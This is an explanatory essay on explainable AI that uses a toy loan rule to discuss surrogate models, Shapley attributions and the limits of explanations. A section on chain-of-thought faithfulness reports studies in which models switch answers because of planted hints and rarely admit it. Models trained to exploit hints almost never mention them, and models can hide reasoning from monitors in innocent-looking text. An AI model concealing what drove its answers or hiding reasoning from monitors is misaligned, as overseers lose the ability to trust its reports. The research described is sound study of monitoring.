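Comparison alone isn't enough. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put too few limits on what counts as a relevant answer. If the lender considers star signs relevant, "because you are a Gemini and Ben is a Leo" would count as an explanation on his account. Lipton avoids this by requiring a cause, and Woodward's test also excludes it, since changing her star sign wouldn't change the decision. The contrast can only select among the factors the decision depends on.

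In the spider experiment, swapping "spider" for "ant" shows why the model answered 8 and not 6, but the researchers would need a different experiment to explain why it wrote a numeral and not the word "eight".

### How people explain things to each other

The computer scientist Tim Miller thought XAI researchers relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he reviewed more than 250 publications, many of them from psychology and philosophy, on how people explain things to each other.

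Miller found that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened rather than another, usually because something surprised them, and that they often leave the alternative unstated. In one of his examples, a program identifies arthropods in pictures. Someone who asks why it labelled a picture "spider" and not "beetle" wants to hear that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six, not the program's other information about spiders.

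People also rarely want all the causes of an event. They pick one or two, preferring unusual ones. After a house fire they mention the faulty wiring, although the fire needed oxygen just as much. Probabilities usually satisfy them less than causes do. If a lender writes only that 30 per cent of similar applicants default, the applicant will still want to know what makes them default.

Finally, explanations are social. They are part of a conversation, and people adjust them to what they think the listener already knows. The applicant knows that she has a debt but may not know that it counted. An engineer repairing the model knows that debt counts but may need to hear that this applicant's debt field was blank.

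These findings describe what people do and accept, and people can accept very poor explanations. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy and gave no reason, 60 per cent of people agreed. When the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93 per cent agreed, about as many as for a real reason. With twenty pages to copy, the empty reason worked no better than giving none. People may be more careful when more is at stake, but a lender still couldn't conclude from its customers' satisfaction that its explanations are good.

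Miller's findings therefore need separate assessments. The preference for contrastive explanations is more than a matter of taste, because which fact made the difference depends on the comparison. An explanation that ignores the comparison may answer a different question from the one asked.

Explanations have to select among causes, but the way people select can mislead them. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a debt and short residence. Nine in ten applicants have a debt, but only one in ten has short residence. People who prefer unusual causes will blame the refusal on short residence, although the lender's rule treats the two alike. The applicant may then wait years to become a long-standing resident when she could have cleared her debt in a month. For someone who wants to act, the cause she can most easily change is more useful than the most unusual one.

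The social side of explanation is a good guide to what to tell someone, as long as what they hear is true of the model. Whether a simpler but inaccurate explanation is ever acceptable is a separate dispute. Adapting an explanation to the listener can also turn into flattery, for instance if a lender mentions only the reasons that applicants find least offensive.

The applicant can't ask a letter questions, so the lender has to guess which comparison she has in mind. If she can question a clerk, or a program that runs the lender's model on altered applications, she can choose the comparison herself. For example, after hearing that her debt counted against her, she might ask what would have happened if she had the same debt but had lived at her address for longer, and learn that the lender would have approved her.

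## Whether an explanation may be inaccurate

A lender that simplifies its model for an applicant may tell her something that isn't quite true of the model. Scientists simplify all the time, but an inaccurate explanation can do harm when an applicant, a doctor or a regulator acts on the part that is wrong.

### Rudin's dilemma

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should stop relying on such explanations when a decision has serious consequences. She uses "explanation" in the sense she finds most common in XAI, to mean a second model, or surrogate, that reproduces most of what a black box does. The surrogate is wrong wherever it differs from the black box, and if it never differed, nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes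 the other 10 per cent, and the people who receive its explanations can't tell whether theirs are among the wrong ones. Rudin concludes that they can't trust the explanations or the model.

A surrogate for the lender's rule might be "approve if income is sufficient and there is no debt". It agrees with the lender on seven of the eight possible applicants. The exception is someone with sufficient income, a debt and long residence, whom the lender approves and the surrogate refuses. The refused applicant from the earlier examples has short residence, so the surrogate gets her decision right. But if she uses it to work out whether long residence would have changed the decision, she will wrongly conclude that the lender would still have refused her. The surrogate's error about one kind of applicant therefore also makes it wrong about the prospects of anyone who could become that kind.

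The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. If a huge network computes only the lender's short rule, the rule matches the network's output on every input without being the network. Rudin could reply that the lender should then discard the network and use the rule, which is sensible advice.

The second half applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. Other explanations can be incomplete and still accurate. For example, "With long residence you would have got the loan" is true, although it covers only one applicant and leaves out nearly everything the model does.

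Rudin also objects that some explanations are incomplete. In her example, the heatmaps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a picture of a husky. Both may correctly show where the network found its evidence, but neither shows how it used that evidence. Researchers often publish only the heatmap for the correct label, so readers don't learn that the one for the wrong label would have looked similar.

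Rudin also points out that a surrogate can predict a model's outputs well while using features the model doesn't use. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the American data she has worked with, both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could do fairly well with the rule "this person will be arrested because he is black". Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, the sentencing and parole system, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. She replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history.

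She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions". The new name would help, because a bad account of how a model works may still be a good summary of what it does to people. An examiner who wants to know whether black defendants get higher scores needs that summary, regardless of which features the model uses.

### An error that hides a disparity

How often a surrogate agrees with its model is also a poor guide to how much harm it can do. The lender's surrogate is wrong about one of the eight kinds of applicant, but that kind may be common or rare.

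The examiner who suspected that long residence was a proxy for birth in the country had found a disparity among 1,000 applicants who had sufficient income and a debt. The lender approved 700 of them, refusing 20 per cent of the native-born and 70 per cent of the foreign-born. The surrogate refuses all 1,000 because they all have a debt.

If the lender has 10,000 applicants and these are the only ones with sufficient income and a debt, the surrogate is wrong about 700 people and agrees with the lender 93 per cent of the time. But it refuses everyone in this group, native-born and foreign-born alike, so the disparity between them disappears. An examiner who tested the surrogate instead of the lender's model would clear the lender of what she had come to investigate.

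Philosophers who defend inaccurate explanations need some way to reject this one.

### Páez on understanding without truth

Hempel required an explanation's premises to be true, a condition philosophers call *factivity*. Without it, Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, would count as an explanation of the planets' movements. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accepts this condition and argues that nobody can meet it for an opaque model. He therefore wants XAI to aim at understanding, which he thinks is compatible with some falsehood.

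His example is an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. The physics is, strictly speaking, false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand why the bridge fell. An underground railway map distorts distances and tunnel routes, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way, provided that the lines, stations and interchanges are right.

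Páez overstates the case for giving up on truth. One of his reasons is that many networks involve randomness, but in a later chapter, *Axe the X in XAI*, he accepts that a trained model doesn't behave randomly. There he argues that nobody can verify a network's parameters, because many different settings would predict equally well. That would matter to an outsider who had to infer the parameters from the outputs, but the lender can open a file and see whether its weights are 3, 1 and 1 or 3, 2 and 2. His better argument is the familiar one that seeing a large network's parameters isn't enough to explain its output.

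Páez takes a standard for acceptable falsehood from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls a model "true enough" if it is approximately true, if it departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or if it is false only in "a range of cases we do not care about". The last condition depends on who "we" are. If the lender's marketing department wants to know roughly which customers to send advertisements to, it may not care about people with debts, and the surrogate is then true enough for that purpose. The surrogate is not true enough for the examiner, because people with debts matter most to her.

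That seems the right verdict, but it doesn't protect an examiner who hasn't yet realised which cases she cares about. As a further safeguard, Páez says a surrogate should come with clear information about its limits. The lender would have to warn her that its surrogate fails for applicants with sufficient income, a debt and long residence. In such a small example, the warning and the surrogate together amount to the lender's actual rule. With a larger model, the warning might be only that the surrogate is unreliable for people with debts. She would then know to test the model itself on those people.

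In the later chapter, Páez tests whether people understand a model by whether they can use it successfully. People who understand it can say what would happen if the input were different, or can repair the model, profit from it or game it. The refused applicant might ask separately what the decision would be if she had a lower income, no debt or a long residence. Using the surrogate, she would get the first two answers right and the third wrong. Páez allows that understanding comes in degrees, so he could say that she has some.

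He prefers surrogates of this general kind to individual counterfactual explanations, which he says show how to change an output but not why the change works. Someone told only that one applicant would have got a loan without her debt doesn't know whether the same is true of other applicants. Still, the applicant's two counterfactuals are both true, while the surrogate is wrong about residence. If she wants to know what to do next, the counterfactuals are a better explanation.

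One of his examples also supports Rudin's view more than his own. He cites a short list of if-then rules for estimating stroke risk, which performed about as well as several more complex methods. But its developers, including Rudin, trained the rules directly on patients' records, so the list is an interpretable model rather than a surrogate for another model.

### Idealisations and their limits

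The philosopher Will Fleisher defends surrogates by comparing them with the idealised models of science. Physicists, for example, treat gas molecules as points without size and still learn how pressure depends on temperature. According to Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Fleisher holds that someone understands why a thing happened if she grasps and accepts an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and can use that information. He sees no reason in principle to reject a surrogate merely because it is imperfect.

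His main example is LIME, a method that builds a surrogate for the neighbourhood of a single input. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more importance to the versions closest to the original. The weights in the linear model are the explanation.

A simplified version for the refused applicant changes one fact in her record at a time. The lender refuses her as she is and would still refuse her if her income were insufficient, but it would approve her if she had no debt or if she had long residence. A linear model fits these four results exactly if it gives income a weight of 0, gives having no debt and having long residence a weight of 1 each, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. It therefore approves everyone who has no debt or has long residence.

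| Sufficient income | No debt | Long residence | Lender | Surrogate: income and no debt | LIME-style surrogate: no debt or long residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | **refuse** | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | refuse | refuse | **approve** |
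| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse | **approve** |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse | **approve** |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The new surrogate matches the lender's decision for only five of the eight possible applicants, while the old one matches it for seven. Yet the new one is the better explanation for this applicant, because it gives correct answers to all three of her questions. It is also correct for everyone else with sufficient income, including the people the examiner was worried about. This supports Fleisher's claim that a surrogate can be useful without being faithful everywhere.

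It also shows how to avoid the dilemma. If the lender adds "for applicants with sufficient income", the surrogate makes no false predictions and becomes a true statement about some of the model's inputs. There is no need for a philosophical defence of falsehood when a simplification comes with an accurate account of where it applies.

Developers of large models usually can't supply such a statement. Knoks and Raleigh sympathise with Fleisher but think this makes a neural network harder to idealise than a gas. Physicists who ignore the size of molecules do so deliberately and know roughly when it will matter, for example when the gas is strongly compressed. Someone who builds a surrogate for a neural network often doesn't know what the network does, so she can't say what the surrogate omits or when the omission will matter. In the loan example, we could tell good surrogates from bad ones only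 because we already knew the lender's rule.

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) answers Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. She argues that science has never required strict truth, since scientists distort things deliberately, and then asks what separates an idealisation from a deceptive "explanation".

The examiner's case suggests that a distortion is easier to defend if whoever introduced it knows it is there, tells people about it and has checked that it does not change the answer to their question. The debt surrogate fails the last condition, so it can mislead the examiner even if the lender built it in good faith and does not know that it hides anything. If the lender does know, it can choose whichever surrogate makes it look best.

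One could also doubt whether the false part of an idealisation ever contributes to understanding. The debt surrogate helps the applicant because debt does count against her, and leaving out residence only makes the surrogate shorter. On this stricter view, people learn from the true parts of a simplified model and accept the false parts for convenience. Fleisher's practical conclusion would still hold, since convenience matters a great deal when the alternative is examining a billion weights. But a developer would have to justify each distortion by the effort it saves.

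### Asking a model for its reasons

Rudin's remedy is to use an interpretable model from the start. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, repeats Rudin's criticisms but argues that this is no longer possible in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

Leonelli instead proposes that a language model read a claim for benefits and extract the facts, and that a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of probabilities that experts have approved in advance, draw the conclusions. A claimant could then challenge a particular link in the diagram. Leonelli acknowledges that the weak point is the translation from ordinary language into the diagram's categories. If the language model misreads a claimant's letter and records that she has a job, the Bayesian network will produce the wrong decision, even though every step in its derivation is correct.

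Unlike the lender's network, a language model can produce an account of its own reasoning, called a chain of thought. This raises the question of how anyone could check whether that account is faithful to what the model computes.

Researchers commonly test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint has evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If a model switches from A to C because of the remark about the professor but justifies C only with chemistry, its explanation is unfaithful.

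Researchers at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen ran a test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chen's team also trained models with rewards for exploiting hints. The models exploited the hints more, but mentioned them in less than 2 per cent of cases.

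Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases that he could assess, a hint changed the model's answer, and the model acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of those. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and the number of parameters a model used did little to predict it. The rate also varied greatly with the type of hint.

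| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

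The models' explanations mentioned hints that involved breaking rules most often, and hints that applied social pressure least often. The explanations are therefore more helpful for monitoring a model for cheating than for checking whether it is simply agreeing with a person who sounds important.

The absolute figures are less certain than the pattern. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the rate in the earlier study. Young gives three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since then, and his standard for an acknowledgement was broader.

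The definition of an acknowledgement can greatly change the results. Young's main method was to have another language model judge whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint. A second method began by searching for keywords and counted any match as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the acknowledgement rate was 53.9 per cent under the first method and 97.3 per cent under the second. A chain of thought that mentions the professor, includes a statement that the problem will be worked out independently and then reaches the professor's answer would count as an acknowledgement under the second method but might well not under the first.

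Many products show only the final answer, so users may not see the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases and the final answer in about 28.6 per cent, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of these mentions. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young describes this as suppression, but some models may just have kept their answers short because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer.

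### Unfaithful or only incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) point out a more basic difficulty with the test. A short text can't mention everything that influenced a huge computation. An account that omits the hint is incomplete, but what it includes may still be correct.

Researchers tried the hint test on three small models, which failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They then applied two other tests to these failures. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain of thought had affected it. In the other, they altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single step of the reasoning, and checked whether this changed the answer it gave without writing any reasoning. Many of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed these tests. With one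 of the models, at least half of the cases that the researchers could check by unlearning contained a step that affected the answer.

These tests measure something different from the first one, so it isn't surprising that their results disagree. A language model might refuse a loan because the file contains a note from the branch manager saying "I don't like the look of this one", but write three sentences about the applicant's debt. If the model would have approved her without those sentences, they contribute to the refusal and would pass the test with the three dots. The applicant would still not know that the manager's note had decided her case.

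Zaman and Srivastava also generated up to 128 answers to each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of several would mention the hint. With the professor hint, one model's figure rose to nearly 90 per cent over sixteen attempts. They take this as evidence that single answers leave the hint out for lack of space. But repetition alone could produce that figure. A model with a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint on every attempt and every question would mention it at least once in sixteen attempts about 89 per cent of the time. The higher figure also doesn't apply to an applicant, who receives only one letter. More attempts made little difference when the researchers hid the hint in data attached to the question or marked the suggested answer with black squares.

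Their distinction between unfaithful and incomplete accounts is right, and a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of a chain of thought is invented. But whether an omission is acceptable depends on what the reader needs to know, as it did for the surrogate that left out residence. A student who wants help with a chemistry problem doesn't need to hear about the professor, but someone who wants to know why the model changed its answer does.

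A chain of thought can also be useful to a monitor without being complete. If a model that is planning to cheat usually writes something about cheating, a monitor will catch many attempts, even though the text leaves out much of the model's computation. Young cites researchers who defend monitoring for this reason, and others who have shown that models can hide reasoning in text that looks innocent to human readers.

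### Feeling informed and catching errors

An inaccurate explanation is most dangerous when it leaves people sure that they understand. Knoks and Raleigh report that Boris Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", a false impression of better understanding how a network works. A feeling of understanding can't be the test of an explanation, because a misleading surrogate model may produce it as easily as a good one.

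*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines understanding by what people can do. In the loan example, one would give the applicant an explanation and then ask her what would happen if she had lived at her address for ten years. If she confidently but wrongly answers that the lender would still refuse her, she feels that she understands the decision but cannot predict how it would change.

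Researchers often evaluate explanations without testing them on users. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included a user study. When researchers do test what explanations help people do, they often find modest benefits. Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that heatmaps helped people very little in predicting how an image classifier would label new pictures. In 2021, van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with counterfactuals as explanations of a system's advice. Rules helped people identify which factor had decided a case, but counterfactuals didn't, and neither helped people predict the advice in new cases.

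The format of an explanation also matters. In a study by Huysmans and colleagues, 51 business students solved credit-scoring problems more accurately, more quickly and with more confidence when the rules were in a table than when they were in a decision tree or text. This is a desirable result because accuracy rose along with confidence. The tasks were very simple, though, and Páez notes that business students aren't typical of the people who use such systems.

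Predicting a model's output is still different from noticing that the output is wrong. In 2016, the developers of LIME, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, gave an early demonstration that explanations can help people notice errors. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions, but only 3 did after seeing which parts of the pictures influenced the classifier's output. But anyone could recognise this error once the explanation exposed it, because everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf.

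Doctors did much less well with a similar kind of explanation in a trial that the medical journal *JAMA* published in December 2023. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, 73 per cent of their diagnoses were correct. Seeing an ordinary model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and seeing the predictions with a heatmap of the patient's X-ray raised it by 4.4 points.

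Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One, for instance, diagnosed pneumonia far too often in patients aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The heatmaps were supposed to expose the bias by highlighting parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the disease. But highlighting a region doesn't show that the patient's age influenced the prediction, and two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that an AI model could be biased in this way.

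The benefit of an explanation also depends on how well people can do the task without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges explanations by how much they improve decisions on a specific task, and applies this standard to two earlier controlled studies. Explanations helped people detect deceptive reviews, but offered little help in judging whether a text was positive or negative, probably because most readers can already do the second task, while few know the signs of a fake review.

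Designers who try to make explanations more helpful can make them less accurate. According to *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), which is also about fake reviews, explanations that stick closely to the model's internal workings can seem arbitrary to users and give them nothing they can use. Explanations modelled on how people reason are useful and persuasive, but may have little connection with what the model did. The paper questions whether explanations should be judged only by how well they match the model. Perhaps they needn't be when someone is trying to spot a fake review, since good advice is helpful wherever it comes from. But a persuasive explanation that doesn't match the model is worse than none for someone trying to find out whether the model is wrong.

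A completely accurate explanation doesn't guarantee that people will catch a model's errors either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 participants predicted the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model. Participants who could see exactly how the model calculated its price were better at predicting the model's estimate when it used only a few features. But they were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake about an unusual flat, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

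## Why sound explanations of one decision can differ

A decision can have more than one completely accurate explanation. Two analysts who know the lender's rule perfectly can explain the same refusal with different numbers without either making a mistake.

### Dividing a refusal among three facts

Many feature attribution methods use the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way for partners to divide what they earn together. What one partner contributes depends on who has already joined, so Shapley imagined the partners joining one at a time and averaged the change each one makes to the total across every possible order.

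For a model, the features take the place of the partners. An analyst starts from a reference input and switches the features one by one to the applicant's values. Each feature gets the change in output that happens at its own switch, averaged over all orders. With n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

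An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. The refused applicant has I = 1, D = 0 and R = 0. Suppose the reference input is an applicant for whom all three facts hold. Income is the same for both applicants, so it gets 0. If debt switches first, the lender still approves because of the long residence. The decision changes to a refusal only when residence switches too, so residence gets −1 and debt gets 0. If residence switches first, these values are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, debt and residence get −½ each.

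Now suppose that none of the three facts holds for the reference applicant. The lender refuses both applicants, who differ only in income. Switching income from 0 to 1 doesn't get a loan for someone with a debt and short residence, so all three features get 0.

An analyst could also forget about orders and change one fact at a time. If the refused applicant had no debt, the lender would approve, and the same goes for long residence, so each of these gets 1. Starting from the approved applicant instead, the analyst could give her either the debt or the short residence. The lender would still approve, so each gets 0. (Insufficient income would lose her the loan, but the refused applicant doesn't have insufficient income, so that change isn't part of the comparison.)

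| Calculation | Income | Debt | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, compared with someone for whom all three facts hold | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| Shapley value, compared with someone for whom none holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct one fact about the refused applicant | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Give the approved applicant one fact from the refused applicant's record | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows differ because each answers a different question, not because anyone is ignorant of the rule, which has only eight cases. The first row divides the gap between an approval and a refusal. The second compares two refusals, so there is no gap to divide, and an applicant would be wrong to read its zeros as "my debt made no difference". The third is about what the applicant could do next, and the fourth is about whether a debt or short residence is enough on its own for a loan to be refused.

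The Shapley values add up to −1 in the first row and 0 in the second, which in each case is the difference between the two outputs. The numbers in the third row add up to 2, although an approval counts as only 1. This is correct, because either change alone would be enough for approval.

### Choosing the comparison

The eight possible reference applicants produce seven different sets of Shapley values for this one refusal. As with integrated gradients, the whole −1 goes to debt if the reference is Ben and to residence if it is Carla. The result is stranger if the reference applicant has insufficient income, no debt and long residence. The lender refuses that person too, but the original applicant's income gets +⅔, while her debt and residence get −⅓ each.

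SHAP, a popular attribution method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, usually averages over many reference cases, such as the training data. If the lender's data contain all eight kinds of applicant equally often, SHAP assigns 5/24 to income and −7/24 each to debt and residence. Averaging makes the choice of reference less visible, but the result still depends on which applicants are in the data.

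Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, deliberately uses this dependence. In one example, Bert and Ernie have the same medical data and both want to lower their risk of diabetes, but Bert doesn't want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie doesn't want to eat less fat. Watson chooses the reference cases to suit each man's preferences, so they get different Shapley values for the same data and model. This seems sensible, since an explanation centred on carbohydrates would be little use to Bert.

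### What an attribution does not reveal about changes

People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed. In 2021 Ruishan Liu and colleagues analysed the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the trial's overall survival result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences aren't reliable in general.

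The theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the reference, or its average output over the references if there are many. A method is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

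Suppose someone wants to know which of two ways a model behaves when one feature varies a little around its present value. For instance, the output might rise with income or fall with it. The theorem is that, for sufficiently flexible models, no test that relies only on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better answer than random guessing. Call the two possibilities A and B. The test's specificity is its lowest chance of not reporting B, over all the models that behave in way A. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of reporting B, over all the models that behave in way B. Then

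specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose a lender scores applicants by their monthly income alone. An applicant with €3,000 scores 0.4, and the reference applicant, with €2,000, scores 0.6. Any complete method must attribute −0.2 to income, the difference between their scores, but two models with this same attribution can respond differently to a pay rise. In one possible model, the score falls until €2,800 and then starts to rise, so a small pay rise would help the applicant. In another, the score keeps falling beyond €3,000, so a pay rise would hurt her. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

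The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously and that some of the reference cases lie outside the range the person is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues think the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a fairly rich class of functions that can vary freely outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The theorem doesn't cover the lender's yes/no rule, although the zeros in the second row of the table show the same problem on a small scale.

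A guarantee that covers all models is hard to meet, and attributions might be more reliable on the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the attributions to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's slope near the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

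There are ways around the theorem. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour correctly. If the question is only about extremely small changes, the model's slope at that point answers it. For larger changes, an analyst can define the question exactly and try the changes out on the model, which works but takes a lot of computing. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 trials would be enough to test whether the output responds to any of ten pixels in a watermark. The test would detect a significant response more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms, provided there is a limit on how sharply the output can change. The refused applicant's case needs only three trials, one for each fact. As Suzuki and Wang (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, the theorem does not apply to other kinds of explanation, though complexity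 places separate limits on those.

### Advice that has to jump

A second theorem concerns explanations used as advice. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that, for some models, no attribution method can be both *recourse sensitive* and *robust*, though people might reasonably want both. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever a person could get the result she wants by a change within her reach, the attribution points towards such a change. It is robust if a tiny difference in the input never makes the attribution change abruptly.

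Their main example is a website that rejects profile photos with too little contrast between the person and the background. Let x be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person, and suppose the site accepts a photo if x is at least 3 or at most −3. A user can change x by up to 4. If x is −2, the user has to darken the background, because lightening it would raise x to 2 at most. If x is 2, the user has to lighten it. If x is between −1 and 1, either change works.

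So the attribution must be negative at −2 and positive at 2. If it never jumps, it must pass through zero, which can only happen between −1 and 1. A user whose photo falls at that point gets no direction, even though either direction would work.

The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, that some possible inputs are further apart than a person can move, and that the person's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change. It also assumes that some people aren't satisfied with their present result but would be with another. Under these conditions, at least one problematic model exists, though not every model has to be problematic. Because the problem already arises with a simple quadratic function, Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most models used in practice.

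Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. Suppose a lender approves people with sufficient income if they either owe less than a certain amount or have lived at their address for five years. To find the smallest change that would get an applicant approved, the lender counts €100 of debt as equal to one month of waiting. One applicant owes €500 too much and is six months short of five years, so the smallest change for her is to pay off the €500. Her neighbour is also six months short but owes €700 too much, so the smallest change for him is to wait. Both applicants receive correct explanations but different advice, even though their situations are nearly identical.

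The conflict disappears if the model is linear and people only want to be approved. More generally, it disappears if the approved region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved cases is also approved. Each applicant then has a single nearest approved case, which moves smoothly as the applicant's situation changes. The "or" in the lender's rule makes its approved region non-convex, since someone halfway between a debt-free newcomer and a long-term resident with a large debt may fail both tests.

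Two other solutions change the explanation. It could refer to a more abstract feature, so that the website would recommend more contrast instead of a lighter or darker background. Or it could list every direction of change that would work, so that the refused applicant and her neighbour would both read that either clearing the debt or staying longer would be enough. That list changes much more gradually than a single recommendation. If neither solution is possible, Fokkema and colleagues prefer advice that works to advice that never changes abruptly, which is surely right from the applicant's point of view.

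### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. Most didn't care whether the methods' numbers matched, since 24 thought that numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

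Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. *Feature agreement* is the fraction of the top features that two explanations share. *Rank agreement* counts only the shared features that are also in the same position. If one explanation's top three features are, in order, debt, residence and income, and the other's are residence, debt and age, feature agreement is two-thirds and rank agreement is zero. Krishna and colleagues applied such measures to six explanation methods, eight models and four datasets, and found frequent disagreement across kinds of model and data.

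They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. This is the more worrying result because disagreement between methods that answer different questions is harmless if the user knows which question she is asking, but few of these people seem to have chosen on that basis.

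*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control how much explanations disagree when they train a model. This could spare them some confusion, but agreement isn't always a good sign. In the loan example, the Shapley values and the one-at-a-time changes ought to differ, and an analyst who forced them to match would have to change the lender's rule or answer at least one question wrongly.

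### Many mechanisms in one small network

Looking inside the network may not end these disputes. Attribution methods summarise how outputs depend on inputs, and a function can have many summaries. The hope that looking inside will settle the matter assumes that the network has only one mechanism.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three units each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logical steps can produce XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. The researchers wanted to know which method the network used, and where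 in the network it happened.

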